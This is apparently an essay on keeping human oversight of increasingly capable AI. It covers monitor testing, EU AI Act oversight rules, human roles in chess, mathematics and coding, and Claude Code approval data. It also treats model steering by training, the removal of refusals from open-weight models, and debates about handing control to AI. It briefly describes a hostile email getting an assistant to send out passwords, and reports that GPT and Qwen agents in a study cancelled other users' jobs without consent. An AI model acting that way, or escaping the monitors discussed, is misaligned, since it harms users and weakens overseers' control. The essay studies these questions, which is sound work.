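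People can still have meaningful control in this arrangement. Nobody can smell carbon monoxide, but a homeowner with a detector can decide where to put it and what to do when it sounds, and someone can test it with a known amount of gas. Similarly, people can decide what counts as harmful AI behavior, test the monitors on cases with known answers, and keep the power to shut the system down. OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. These activities give people some control, but they do not put a person in the loop for each decision, since most actions take effect without anyone seeing them.

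Unlike a gas detector, which has nothing in common with the gas, a monitor built from the same model as the agent it watches may have the same blind spots. Testers can also plant only the problems they know how to construct, so a monitor that scores well may still miss problems that only a far more capable system could cause. monika_j and Hobbhahn propose putting independent evaluators inside AI companies to test whether the monitors cover every internal use, detect misbehaviour and deserve trust. Apollo Research has announced a first pilot with OpenAI. Such evaluators would address a company's conflict of interest in grading its own monitors, but they would also need AI tools, and those tools would need testing too.

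### What European law requires of overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring. *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. This writes the safety reason for oversight into law, but the Article does not require the overseer's decisions to be better than the system's.

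The Article lists what overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". A large capability gap affects some of these abilities much more than others.

| What the overseer must be able to do | With a large capability gap |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies | Difficult without other tools, because a subtle failure may look like good work |
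| Stay aware of automation bias | Possible, but awareness may not be enough to prevent it |
| Interpret the output correctly, using available tools | Only as reliable as the tools |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Possible, but she may not know when she should |
| Interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state | Possible as long as the system complies |

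A person could keep the last two powers however large the gap in ability, but knowing when to use them is much harder. Suppose a hiring system rejects slightly more disabled applicants than it should and gives a plausible reason every time. An overseer who reads the rejections one by one may approve them all. She could still find the problem by comparing rejection rates for disabled and non-disabled applicants with equal qualifications. This takes only simple statistics, and she doesn't need to judge candidates better than the system does. Effective oversight of a superior system may often mean checking patterns instead of individual decisions, though someone has to know which patterns to look for.

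Article 14 usually does not require a person to approve each decision, but it does for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although the law allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum. The two checks add little unless the checkers can compare the faces themselves rather than simply trusting the software.

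These requirements do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). According to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas of use, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that other EU laws already regulate. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management.

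Even with standards, regulators may struggle to tell whether oversight is effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests cannot easily handle a requirement for effective oversight. An inspector can test whether a stop button works, but that test doesn't show whether the overseer would know when to press it. She could plant errors and count how many the overseer catches, as researchers did with radiologists, but Article 14 sets no pass mark.

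## Chess, Go, mathematics and software after AI caught up

Chess players have lived with stronger programs for almost thirty years, and many mathematicians and programmers now work with AI that outperforms them at much of their job. Their experience extends beyond the single afternoon covered by an experiment with planted errors. It shows which parts of the work people kept and whether the results would be worse without human involvement.

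### Chess

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The next year, Kasparov and Veselin Topalov played a six-game match in León, Spain, in which each could consult a chess program and a database of a million games, according to History of Information's *The First "Advanced" or "Freestyle" or "Centaur" Human & Computer Chess Event*. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier, but this match ended 3–3. Kasparov's superior calculation counted for less when both players had a program to check their moves.

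For some years a person could still make the best programs stronger. In 2005 the site Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament open to any mixture of people and machines. The blog post *the chess master and the computer* (2010) reproduces Kasparov's account, which says the human-machine teams dominated even the strongest computers. With four teams left, ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) concluded that the most powerful chess player on the planet was a grandmaster with a computer. Four days later, ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reported that two amateurs with three computers had won. The winners, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, had the ratings of ordinary club players, so they can hardly have contributed better chess. Kasparov attributed their success to their skill at directing the computers to look deeply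 into the right positions.

That skill soon became less valuable. At the sixth freestyle event, in 2007, the program Rybka won the qualifying round playing on its own, as the correspondence grandmaster Arno Nickel reported in *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*. Rybka ran on 32 processors, which partly explains the result.

*Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, by the computer scientist Kenneth Regan, suggests that the teams' lead was never clear-cut. Regan used a stronger engine (chess program) from 2013 to assess the moves in 850 performances by freestyle teams from 2005 to 2008 and about as many by engines alone. The teams chose the 2013 engine's preferred move more often, and took 85 of the top 100 places on this measure, but they did slightly worse than the engines when ranked by the average size of their mistakes. The comparison is rough, partly because some engines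 had more time per game.

The period in which people could improve on a chess program that would beat them seems to have lasted roughly a decade, though nobody can date its end exactly. By 2010, the mathematician Timothy Chow was writing in *AI in Chess/Kasparov* that the amount a human could contribute "keeps shrinking". In top correspondence chess, where players may use engines and have days for each move, nearly all games now end in draws, so the results hardly show whether the person adds anything.

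People kept playing chess after AI caught up. Professionals prepare with engines and then compete without them, under rules that treat a hidden phone as cheating. Engines have their own championship, which far fewer people watch. Spectators evidently want to see what a person can do, and the strength of the moves is only part of the appeal.

### Go

AlphaGo, a program by Google DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) studied what happened to human play afterwards. They used a superhuman program to score 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021 against the moves it would have played.

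According to Scientific American's summary of the findings, the quality of human Go moves stayed roughly level for 66 years and then began to climb. Players also introduced new moves earlier in the game. Before AlphaGo, new moves were on average worse than familiar ones, but afterwards they became associated with better play. A program scored the moves, so players who memorised the moves it rated highly would score well without understanding them. Even so, the timing makes it likely that people learned from AI.

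The opposite may have happened to the Polish endoscopists, who found fewer growths without AI after they had started using it. One difference is that Go players study with AI but have to compete without it, so they keep practising the skill itself. A hospital could copy this by having doctors examine some patients without AI, but it would have to justify that to the patients.

Go professionals play better because of AI, but they do not make the best programs play better. The closest exception came in 2023, when the American amateur Kellin Pelrine beat a top Go program in 14 of 15 games by slowly encircling its stones in a way that most club players would have noticed. Although another program had found this weakness first, the games give some support to the safety reason for keeping people involved, because they show that a system can be superhuman on average and still have a gap that people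 recognise at once.

### Mathematics

Until 2026, a mathematician who proved a theorem had usually chosen the problem, found the argument and understood it by the time she finished. That year, these activities began to happen separately.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. By his own account, he chose the direction: he wanted to combine two ideas that had worked in a much simpler setting, and he guided Claude to the matching situation in the full problem. But he wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." Some of the mathematics lay outside his expertise, and he published before he had mastered it. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026) ("Young mathematicians lose heart") reports that the effort took about six weeks, and that a month earlier the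 mathematician Terence Tao had expected people and AI to solve the problem together around 2050.

People had even less to do with the ideas in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026), which Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted three days later. A minimum spanning tree is the network with the smallest total length that connects a set of points, such as the least cable that links every house in a village. Computer scientists had wanted an algorithm this fast for decades. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) quotes the three as writing that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". Their own work was to verify the argument carefully, then simplify and clarify it.

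That work can be considerable. On 6 October, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results at once. The next day, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that people had so far understood almost none of the proofs. One of them settled a conjecture that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards for as long as he had known her. She found the paper impossible to read without AI help, and asked an OpenAI model to gather claims that were scattered throughout it.

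Some experts are making such results easier to follow. The exponential-time hypothesis was a conjecture about how slow any method for solving certain logic puzzles must be. After OpenAI refuted it, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler but somewhat less precise proofs. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) recommends starting with O'Donnell's.

But AI also helps with simplifying and explaining. Alpöge's proof was about 17 million lines of computer-checkable code. Five days later, Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic and Claude posted a version of 76,000 lines, as Rubinstein (2026) records in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. Rubinstein, a number theorist, has been writing a guide for human readers with help from three companies' AI systems. By 22 November it ran to 265 pages and still reduced the theorem to 13 hypotheses that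 it did not prove. Computers have checked the code, so the guide's readers can know that the theorem is true, but they do not yet have a complete explanation of why.

So people's contribution to correctness has become small in these cases, and what they add is mostly for other people.

The early-career mathematicians who would do that work in future are discouraged. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, October 2026) reports answers from 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. DeepTech reports that more than three-quarters said the pace of AI was draining their motivation. Over half of those who used AI in their research disliked using it, yet more than 60% paid for a subscription themselves. Radar Digital's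 *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) reports that 76.3% expected more difficulty getting an academic post.

Romero (2026), in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*, interprets these answers as signs of a dying field, but the survey can't establish that. It began as a questionnaire within one department and spread from there, so worried people may have been more likely to answer. Respondents who reported a lower chance of staying also had not necessarily decided to leave. But the survey may understate current concern, because almost everyone answered before OpenAI's October release, and everyone answered before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

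### Software and AI research

Programmers increasingly direct AI and review its code instead of writing code themselves. Anthropic publishes detailed figures on this change, though only for its own products and staff. In an October 2026 securities filing, it reported that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. The amount of code is a poor measure of its value, since a programmer who replaces 1,000 lines with 100 has often improved the program. The company also estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. That estimate comes from ratings by Anthropic's own models, so it depends on how well a model can tell leading from assisting.

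Outside Anthropic, people still make most of the decisions about what to build with Claude Code, a tool in which Claude writes and runs programs for its user. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions, using a model to identify the meaningful decisions in each transcript and classify who made them. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan.

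The way people supervise Claude shows a similar split. The first two figures below are from *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) and the others are from *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), both published by Anthropic.

| What users of Claude Code do | How often |
|---|---|
| Approve Claude's request to take a single action | 97% of requests |
| Reject a plan that Claude proposes | 39% of plans |
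| Let Claude act without any manual approval | About 20% of sessions for new users, over 40% for very experienced ones |
| Interrupt Claude while it is working | 5% of turns for new users, about 9% for experienced ones |

Experienced users approve fewer steps in advance but interrupt more. Anthropic interprets this as a move from checking every action to watching and stepping in. Between August and December 2025, interventions by the company's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

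An approval rate of 97% could mean that nearly all the requests were harmless, so Anthropic tested whether people would notice a harmful one. It hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study, and replaced one permission request per session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 143 of these commands (13.6%), while an automated check blocked 937 (89%). The share that testers stopped fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

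Adding the testers' review to the automated check would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because the testers caught just six of the 116 commands the check missed. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a programmer whose files were at risk. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in a tool that interrupts its customers less. But the gap between the testers and the automated check is so wide that neither point is likely to explain all of it.

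In August, Anthropic made the automated check the default on most of its individual and team plans, in place of asking people to approve each action. It did so partly for safety, which is the usual reason for asking people to approve actions. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to systems that customers depend on.

People seem to contribute more when they know the subject. In the study of 400,000 sessions, 15% of sessions with apparent novices reached their goal with firm evidence, such as passing tests, compared with 28–33% for users with at least intermediate expertise. Programming skill mattered less than knowing the problem. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if she can state exactly which rules her script must enforce and notice the case it gets wrong. When sessions produced code, each of the ten largest occupations came within seven percentage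 points of software engineers' success rate.

This is encouraging for Thinking Machines, but a model judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts, and a smooth session may make its user look more expert. Anthropic also compared people who know more with people who know less and left out sessions that ran without a person, so the study can't show whether an expert improves on Claude working from a good written brief.

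### Choosing the question and understanding the answer

In mathematics and software, people have moved from doing the work to guiding it. In some cases they have also given up much of the guiding, and mainly choose the question and try to understand the answer. (Chess players never chose the question, since the rules set it.) It is not certain that people can keep these two jobs.

Choosing a question can mean predicting which one will prove fruitful, a skill AI could become better at, even if models still do it badly in the tests of research judgment. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude had found a new result as an unintended by-product of a request to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Until now AI has been able to work on famous problems that people posed long ago, but it is using them up quickly. If it learns to find good new ones, a mathematician who insists on picking the problem herself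 may slow the field down.

Choosing a question can also mean saying what one wants, as when a charity prefers a treatment for malaria to one for baldness. People are more likely to keep this part of the choice, but like other preferences, it gives researchers and programmers no special role. Anthropic's figures don't separate what users want from their judgments of quality. When users reject 39% of plans, presumably some of those plans are bad and others are good plans for something the user did not want.

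Understanding is different because nobody can do it for someone else. An AI might explain a proof better than any professor, but the student still has to follow it. So AI cannot take understanding away from people, though it can remove the practical need for it. Moshkovitz hopes mathematics will be "heavenly" for people with vision and creative ideas, with AI helping to check and carry out those ideas. They would need to understand enough to have such ideas, and their ideas would have to stay better than the AI's.

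In *TCS, AI, and the Adults in the Room*, the computer scientist Clément Canonne (2026) urges senior colleagues to decide what their field is for, which could be creating knowledge, teaching it or solving problems for industry. The value of understanding depends on their answer. A company that wants faster software can use the spanning-tree algorithm without reading the proof. If mathematics exists so that people know why things are true, a proof that nobody has read is only half finished. Society would then have to pay for understanding for its own sake, and enough young people would have to want the job.

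In software, understanding also matters for safety, because people who don't know what their code does may not notice if it does something harmful. The volume of code makes it hard to understand. An engineer who could read twice as much code as she contributed in 2024 would read less than a twentieth of what she contributes now.

### Fixed goals and hidden information

Thinking Machines explains its exceptions as cases with a fixed goal and nothing hidden, which fits chess and Go well. A program can play itself millions of times, and the rules determine who won.

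Poker shows that hidden information is not enough to protect people's role. In 2019 the program Pluribus beat top professionals at six-player poker without seeing their cards. But the hidden cards came from a known deck, so Pluribus could practise against itself. Nobody can rehearse a restaurant's Saturday night a million times in the same way. Extensive practice with a reliable score may therefore explain AI's success better than complete information does.

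Mathematics fits the company's description only after someone has stated the theorem. Deciding which conjecture deserves attention and which proof explains the most is open-ended, and people still contribute most to these parts of the work.

Software is a harder case for the theory. Clients often don't know what they want until they see a first version, and important facts about an old system may exist only in one employee's memory. Yet AI has taken over most of the execution. Thinking Machines could reply that it would expect this, since AI took the part that tests can score and left people with the planning. That is a fair reading of the 70% and 20% figures. It also means that most jobs contain both kinds of work, so a field full of hidden knowledge can still lose a large part of its human work.

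Machines can also become able to check more of the work. Programmers have spent decades writing automated tests, which turn some of what a client wants into something a machine can check. A restaurant could partly do the same by measuring its waste, waiting times and repeat customers. Of the interruptions that Anthropic studied, 32% were to supply missing technical context or corrections, which looks like the local knowledge in Hayek's argument. An AI that could read the team's messages would have some of that context. Only 5% of the interruptions were to change the requirements midway, and better access to information could not replace those.

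If Thinking Machines is right, users should keep making most planning decisions as models improve, even when they make almost no decisions about execution. If users' share of the planning also falls while results keep improving, working toward fixed goals was probably only the first thing AI learned to do.

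## Models that users can train and interrupt

Rejecting a plan does a user little good if the model makes the same mistake in its next plan or a week later. Whether the mistake returns depends a good deal on how the user corrects the model.

### Prompts and weights

A language model produces text by running the words it receives through its weights. An instruction in the prompt can change the answer a great deal, but it leaves the weights unchanged, so a correction made this way lasts only while the instruction is in the model's input. Training changes the weights, which can affect every later answer.

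A cook who wants a model to leave out peanuts can say so in a prompt. A prompt is less useful if she wants the model to judge a sauce as she would, because she can't put much of that judgment into words. But she could try a few hundred of the model's suggestions, accept or reject each, and train it on her verdicts. The best argument for training as a way to steer models is that it can draw on this kind of tacit knowledge.

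In a demonstration for Inkling's release, Thinking Machines asked the model to train itself to write without the letter "e", which prompting alone could not reliably achieve. Inkling planned the training, generated the data, ran the job and loaded the new weights. Checking whether a model has taken on someone's judgment is much harder than checking a text for the letter "e", which anyone can do.

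Written notes can also make a correction last. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) describes VibeTrace, a tool that shows users the steps a coding agent has taken and lets them branch off in a new direction. After one user redirected a website's design, VibeTrace turned the correction into a rule that the agent should agree on a visual style with the user before building anything. The agent followed the rule on the next similar project, without any change to its weights.

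### Training a small addition to a large model

Retraining all of a model's weights takes far more hardware than running it. A cheaper method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. For each grid of weights W, the new grid is

W′ = W + γBA

where B and A are two much thinner grids that training adjusts, and γ is a fixed scaling factor. Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, which makes 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they contain 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the original. Their product is a full-sized grid, so the update can alter every weight, but only by combining 16 patterns. It is a bit like editing a photo with 16 sliders that each affect the whole picture.

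Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* found that this restriction usually reduces performance very little. LoRA matched full training on small and medium-sized datasets and fell behind when there was more data than the thin grids could store. When models learned from rewards for correct maths answers, even rank 1 was enough, because such rewards carry so little information. Ten thousand problems with 32 attempts each give 320,000 right-or-wrong verdicts, and the rank-1 update had about 3 million numbers in which to store them.

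So the user's feedback, not the size of the update, probably limits this kind of steering. A shopkeeper who marks 20 answers a day as good or bad supplies at most 7,300 bits of information a year. That might be enough to convey her taste in window displays, but only if the answers she marks are informative.

There are also reasons for caution about LoRA itself. SiliconANGLE (2025) notes that it often produces lower-quality output than full training. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that the two methods leave the weights with very different structures, so models that score alike on one test may behave differently elsewhere. The company's own experiments measured how well models predicted text and solved maths problems. They are good evidence that LoRA can teach a skill, but they did not test whether it can give a model someone's values.

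### Tinker and Inkling

Thinking Machines offers LoRA training through Tinker, which became generally available in December 2025. The customer writes a program that determines what the model learns from, and Tinker runs the training on Thinking Machines' computers. LoRA leaves the original weights fixed, so many customers can share the same hardware, which lowers the cost. According to Thinking Machines, early users included a Princeton team that trained theorem provers and a Stanford group that trained a model to reason about chemistry. These users are specialists who can program, and the company itself gives theorem proving as an example of work with a fixed goal. A restaurant that had improved its menu by training a model would therefore be better evidence for the essay's argument.

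Customers can use Tinker to train Inkling or download Inkling's weights and run it themselves. The model has 975 billion weights, of which 41 billion are active at a time, and its licence lets people modify it freely. But Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) states that even a compressed version needs at least 600 gigabytes of graphics memory, for example on four Nvidia B300 chips, so a restaurant that owned its version of Inkling would probably have to rent the computers to run it.

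Customers who choose a model they can own also give up some capability. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, Inkling scored 54.3% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, whose weights are not public, scored 80.0%. The company also criticises the loop in which new models inherit the character of older ones, but Inkling does not fully escape it. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the final phase of training used data generated by other open models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI. Customers can train away some of the inherited habits if they notice them.

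### Correcting work while it happens

Training is too slow a way to correct a mistake that a user spots halfway through a job. Thinking Machines' *Interaction Models*, a research preview from May 2026, describes a model that users can interrupt while it is responding. An ordinary chatbot takes in nothing new while it is writing, but this model alternates between taking in 200 milliseconds of sound, video and text and producing 200 milliseconds of output. If a user says "no, the other column", it can react mid-sentence. It passes work that needs longer thought, along with the full conversation, to a second model in the background and reports results as they arrive.

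The company mostly measured the quality of the conversation. Its model took 0.40 seconds to respond, compared with 0.57 for the fastest rival. On a benchmark that includes interruptions and background speech, it scored 77.8, and the best rival scored 54.3. On a test of intelligence and instruction-following in spoken conversation, it scored 43.4%, while an OpenAI voice model that had time to reason scored 48.5%. The company acknowledges that very long sessions are still difficult.

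None of these tests compared the results of a long task with and without a person correcting the work, the comparison that matters most for the performance reason. Eight days later, Thinking Machines' *Announcing Interactivity Research Grants* (2026) offered grants of $100,000 for research on interactivity. One suggested topic was how people can follow an agent during a long task and steer it live. The company wanted both methods and evaluations, so it regarded this as an open question in May 2026.

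*When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) simulated users who added, revised or withdrew a request while an agent was working through websites, and found that six strong models still had trouble adapting. In *PILOT in the Loop* (2026), one agent supervised another and redirected it when it made an error or got stuck. The researchers judged that these corrections helped in 6% of successful runs on hard tasks with one model and 20% with another. They found no such cases on easy tasks.

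That suggests live correction can help with difficult work, but the supervisor was also an AI. The result therefore supports making agents interruptible more than it supports having people interrupt them. The evaluation of VibeTrace involved people, and *From Watching to Steering* reports that the tool made agents more efficient and helped users understand and steer them. The evaluation didn't compare users with an AI supervisor, so it can't show whether the corrections had to come from a person. *Hedwig* (2026) describes a coding agent that learns when to ask for help from its user's edits and rejections, which is close to the colleague Thinking Machines has in mind. A controlled study had yet to test whether this makes the agent easier to steer.

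More capable AI may also leave less time for correction. If a background model can do a week's work in ten minutes, a person has only ten minutes to interrupt it, however quickly it responds.

### Guardian angels

The company cites the writer Gwern Branwen (2026) to support its claim that values belong in the weights. *Guardian Angels* proposes that each person have a model trained to emulate their values and preferences. The model would keep learning from everything its owner writes and from her answers to its questions. She would answer the question "what is worth doing?" and leave the work to the model.

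Branwen argues that time spent correcting a model with fixed weights is mostly lost, because the same error can recur in the next session. He also argues that a general-purpose assistant is a security risk because it is built to follow whoever writes the prompt. A hostile email might get it to send someone's passwords to a stranger. He hopes a model with its owner's habits in its weights would treat the email as its owner would. He presents this as speculation.

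Branwen disagrees with Thinking Machines about live conversation and regards fast voice interfaces as a distraction. He thinks a good model should already be able to make any decision that a person could settle with a quick remark. It should ask only a few hard questions a day, and fewer over time for the same amount of work. People would therefore take part less as the model improved, much as the robot in the off-switch game stops deferring once it has learned enough. This design suits people whose preferences are already settled, but live correction is probably better for someone who finds out what she wants by reacting to drafts.

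Some of his examples also stretch the idea of participation. He imagines a model of Congress holding an emergency debate at 4 a.m. while every member is asleep. If the model were accurate, the members' values would influence the outcome, but the members would not take part in the debate.

Branwen wants a guardian angel to make its owner 100 times as productive. For him that would mean publishing up to three essays a day, with about 160 minutes to read, criticise and spot-check each one. He concedes that a guardian angel probably could not oversee millions of superintelligent AIs, and that the idea doesn't solve alignment in general. In summer 2026 he was still exploring a simple prototype based on his own writing, and he has founded a startup to pursue the idea. There are no results yet to support the case for guardian angels.

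### The freedom to remove safeguards

Someone who can change a model's values can also train it to stop refusing harmful requests. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* accepts that refusals are not a durable safeguard once the weights are public, and that a release cannot be undone. Before releasing Inkling, the company trained versions of it to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on dangerous scientific and hacking tasks. These versions performed about as well as other open models, so the company concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk.

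This conclusion depends on Inkling being behind the frontier. The same test would give no such reassurance about the first vastly superhuman model with open weights, because nothing comparable would already be available. The company recognises that its approach must change as its models improve. It hopes developers can leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data without making a model less useful, but admits that a capable model might work out what was missing.

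Another option is to let customers train a model on the provider's computers without giving them the weights. The provider can then monitor what they do and withdraw access. This is safer, but it is a much weaker form of ownership, because the provider can cut off critics as well as criminals. Users may therefore have the least freedom to retrain the most capable models. The essay treats the conflict between ownership and safety as a technical problem, and for models like Inkling it may be one. With vastly superhuman AI, the conflict would be much harder to avoid, because users who are free to retrain a model can train it to ignore an order to stop.

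### What a user can steer without judging the output

Suppose a mayor asks a far more capable AI to design flood defences for her town. She can ask for a two-page summary and see whether she gets one. She can also decide that the school matters more than the golf course and that the plan must not demolish any homes. But she doesn't know whether the embankment should be clay or steel, and overruling the AI on that would probably make the design worse.

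She therefore keeps some control over style, goals and limits, but very little over methods. Her control over goals is incomplete because she has to rely on the AI's or someone else's calculations to know that the school will stay dry. She can enforce the limit on demolition more easily, since she can count the houses on the plan.

Training doesn't remove this difficulty. If the mayor rewards designs that look good to her, the model learns to produce such designs, which may not hold back the water. *The Observability Gap* (2026) examines a milder case, in which people commented on the scene a program had drawn without seeing its code. It argues that such feedback fails to correct coding agents.

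Using an agent may also weaken people's ability to judge methods. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) compared people who built a website with a coding agent to people who used a chatbot but wrote the code themselves. The agent made users more productive, but they understood their code less well. Among agent users, novices submitted code as accurate as the experts' but understood less of it. They could still say what the website was for but were in a poor position to direct changes to how it worked.

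### One agent each, or one for everyone

Pluralism means having many AIs with different values, shaped by different people. Even if every user could steer her own AI perfectly, the AIs might get in each other's way. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested this in four simulated settings with 77 scenarios and up to five models. In each scenario, either a single agent acted for everyone or each user had a separate agent that could message the others. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5.

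| Setting | Size of group | One shared agent | One agent each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers share an overnight budget for AI use | 4 to 16 users | 64% of the best possible value | 30% |
| Programmers share testing machines before a software release | 4 users | 92% of the best possible value | 81% |
| Urgent patients need places in a full clinic calendar | 17 to 52 agents | 84% booked in time, with the displaced patient rebooked | 71% |
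| Friends or travellers share a food order or booking | 4, 8 or 16 users | Honours one user's special request about twice as often | About half as often |

Larger groups did worse partly because many agents did nothing. In the research setting, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of 16. GPT and Qwen agents often cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent, which Opus 5 never did. In the food and travel setting, the user's special request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but often too late to be read before ordering.

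Simple changes closed much of the gap, and sometimes reversed it. In the clinic, clearer instructions about booking urgent patients raised the separate agents' success to 95%, above the shared agent's 84%, though the shared agent did not get the same instructions. A check that made agents read their messages before ordering rescued 73% of failed Opus 5 runs, while simply rerunning them rescued 46%. The other fixes often included a team leader or an agreed order of priorities, which someone has to choose. Paliskara and colleagues warn that such fixes may not be available where groups of agents form on their own.

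The experiment is strong evidence that separate agents can coordinate badly, but it is a limited test of pluralism. Although the agents had different users and requests, the researchers had not trained them to hold different values. Language models helped write the scenarios, and no real users took part. AI judges decided whether an agent had acted without consent, and nobody checked their verdicts against human ones. The main outcomes, however, came directly from the records of each run.

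AI agents that behave alike can also cause problems. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave 50 GPT agents a tip about which road to take and warned them that others might follow it. Nearly all the agents took the same road. The warning raised the average journey from 64 to 95 minutes, though any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. Agents from two other model families shifted in the same direction but didn't all get stuck on one road. This gives some support to the pluralist worry about everyone relying on the same AI.

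The main pluralist reply is that concentrated power could be abused. The shared agent in *Worse Together* served all its users honestly, but Thinking Machines fears that whoever captures a single centre of control could use it for their own ends. In the software setting, a 12% chance that someone would capture the shared agent and leave its users with nothing would cancel its advantage. In the research setting, the chance would have to be 53%. These figures leave out the greatest danger, which is that someone could capture the AI serving a whole country and gain far more than a night's computing budget.

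Having many AIs protects people from concentrated power only if their own AIs are strong enough to matter. Branwen estimates that open models have usually been 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. If AI research accelerates, that delay could become a very large capability gap, and a person's own AI might be little help against the strongest systems.

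## Should people keep control if AI decides better?

Suppose a woman's AI serves her honestly, decides better than she does, and has proved safe. She then has little reason to decide for herself except that it is her life. In autumn 2026, AI executives and their critics began to argue in public about whether a whole society in her position should keep control. The dispute is about "handoverism", which Connor Williams (2026) defines in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* as the belief that humanity should give control to an all-powerful AI, which would then decide the future of the species. No leading AI executive openly proposes that. The disagreement is about smaller transfers of power and whether they would eventually add up to a full handover.

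### The argument from safer cars

People who favour ceding some decisions to AI often start with self-driving cars, according to the Axios report *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Mills, 2026). About 40,000 people die on American roads each year. If self-driving cars caused 80% fewer deaths, each year of delay in switching to them would mean about 32,000 more deaths. Many of the dead would be passengers and pedestrians, who never agreed to take a risk so that someone else could drive. Supporters extend the argument to curing diseases, preventing disasters and protecting people from harming themselves. They say that once AI does these things demonstrably better than anyone, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical.

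The argument for giving AI control is strong for driving. Nearly everyone agrees on what good driving is, anyone can count the deaths, and a bad driver endangers other people. AI control is harder to justify when it protects people from themselves. A mountain climber mostly risks his own life, and an AI that stopped him would overrule his judgment about what his life is for.

Even if AI gets better results, that also doesn't settle what counts as a good result. A lower speed limit saves lives but makes journeys longer, and a town can't use accident statistics alone to decide how much extra travel time to accept for each life saved. The town could let AI drive every car and still set the speed limit itself.

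### What Axios reported and what Amodei denied

Mills reported a consensus among some Anthropic employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. She cited unnamed people familiar with internal discussions and did not say how many employees agree. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has often argued publicly for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

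For Amodei's own views, Mills relied on public remarks, which other people can check.

| Date | Amodei's remark, as Mills reports it | Whether AI would govern people or do a task |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | In one possible future economy, AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people | Govern |
| November 2024 | AI systems will lead research groups and give orders to people | Do a task, though with authority over staff |
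| February 2026 | In "life-critical, safety-critical cases", people will want to turn decisions over to AI | Mostly do tasks |
| February 2026 | Democracies may eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deploy them first | Do a task, but one that involves killing |

Amodei has also said that people will often want to keep a decision for themselves, even when AI would make it better.

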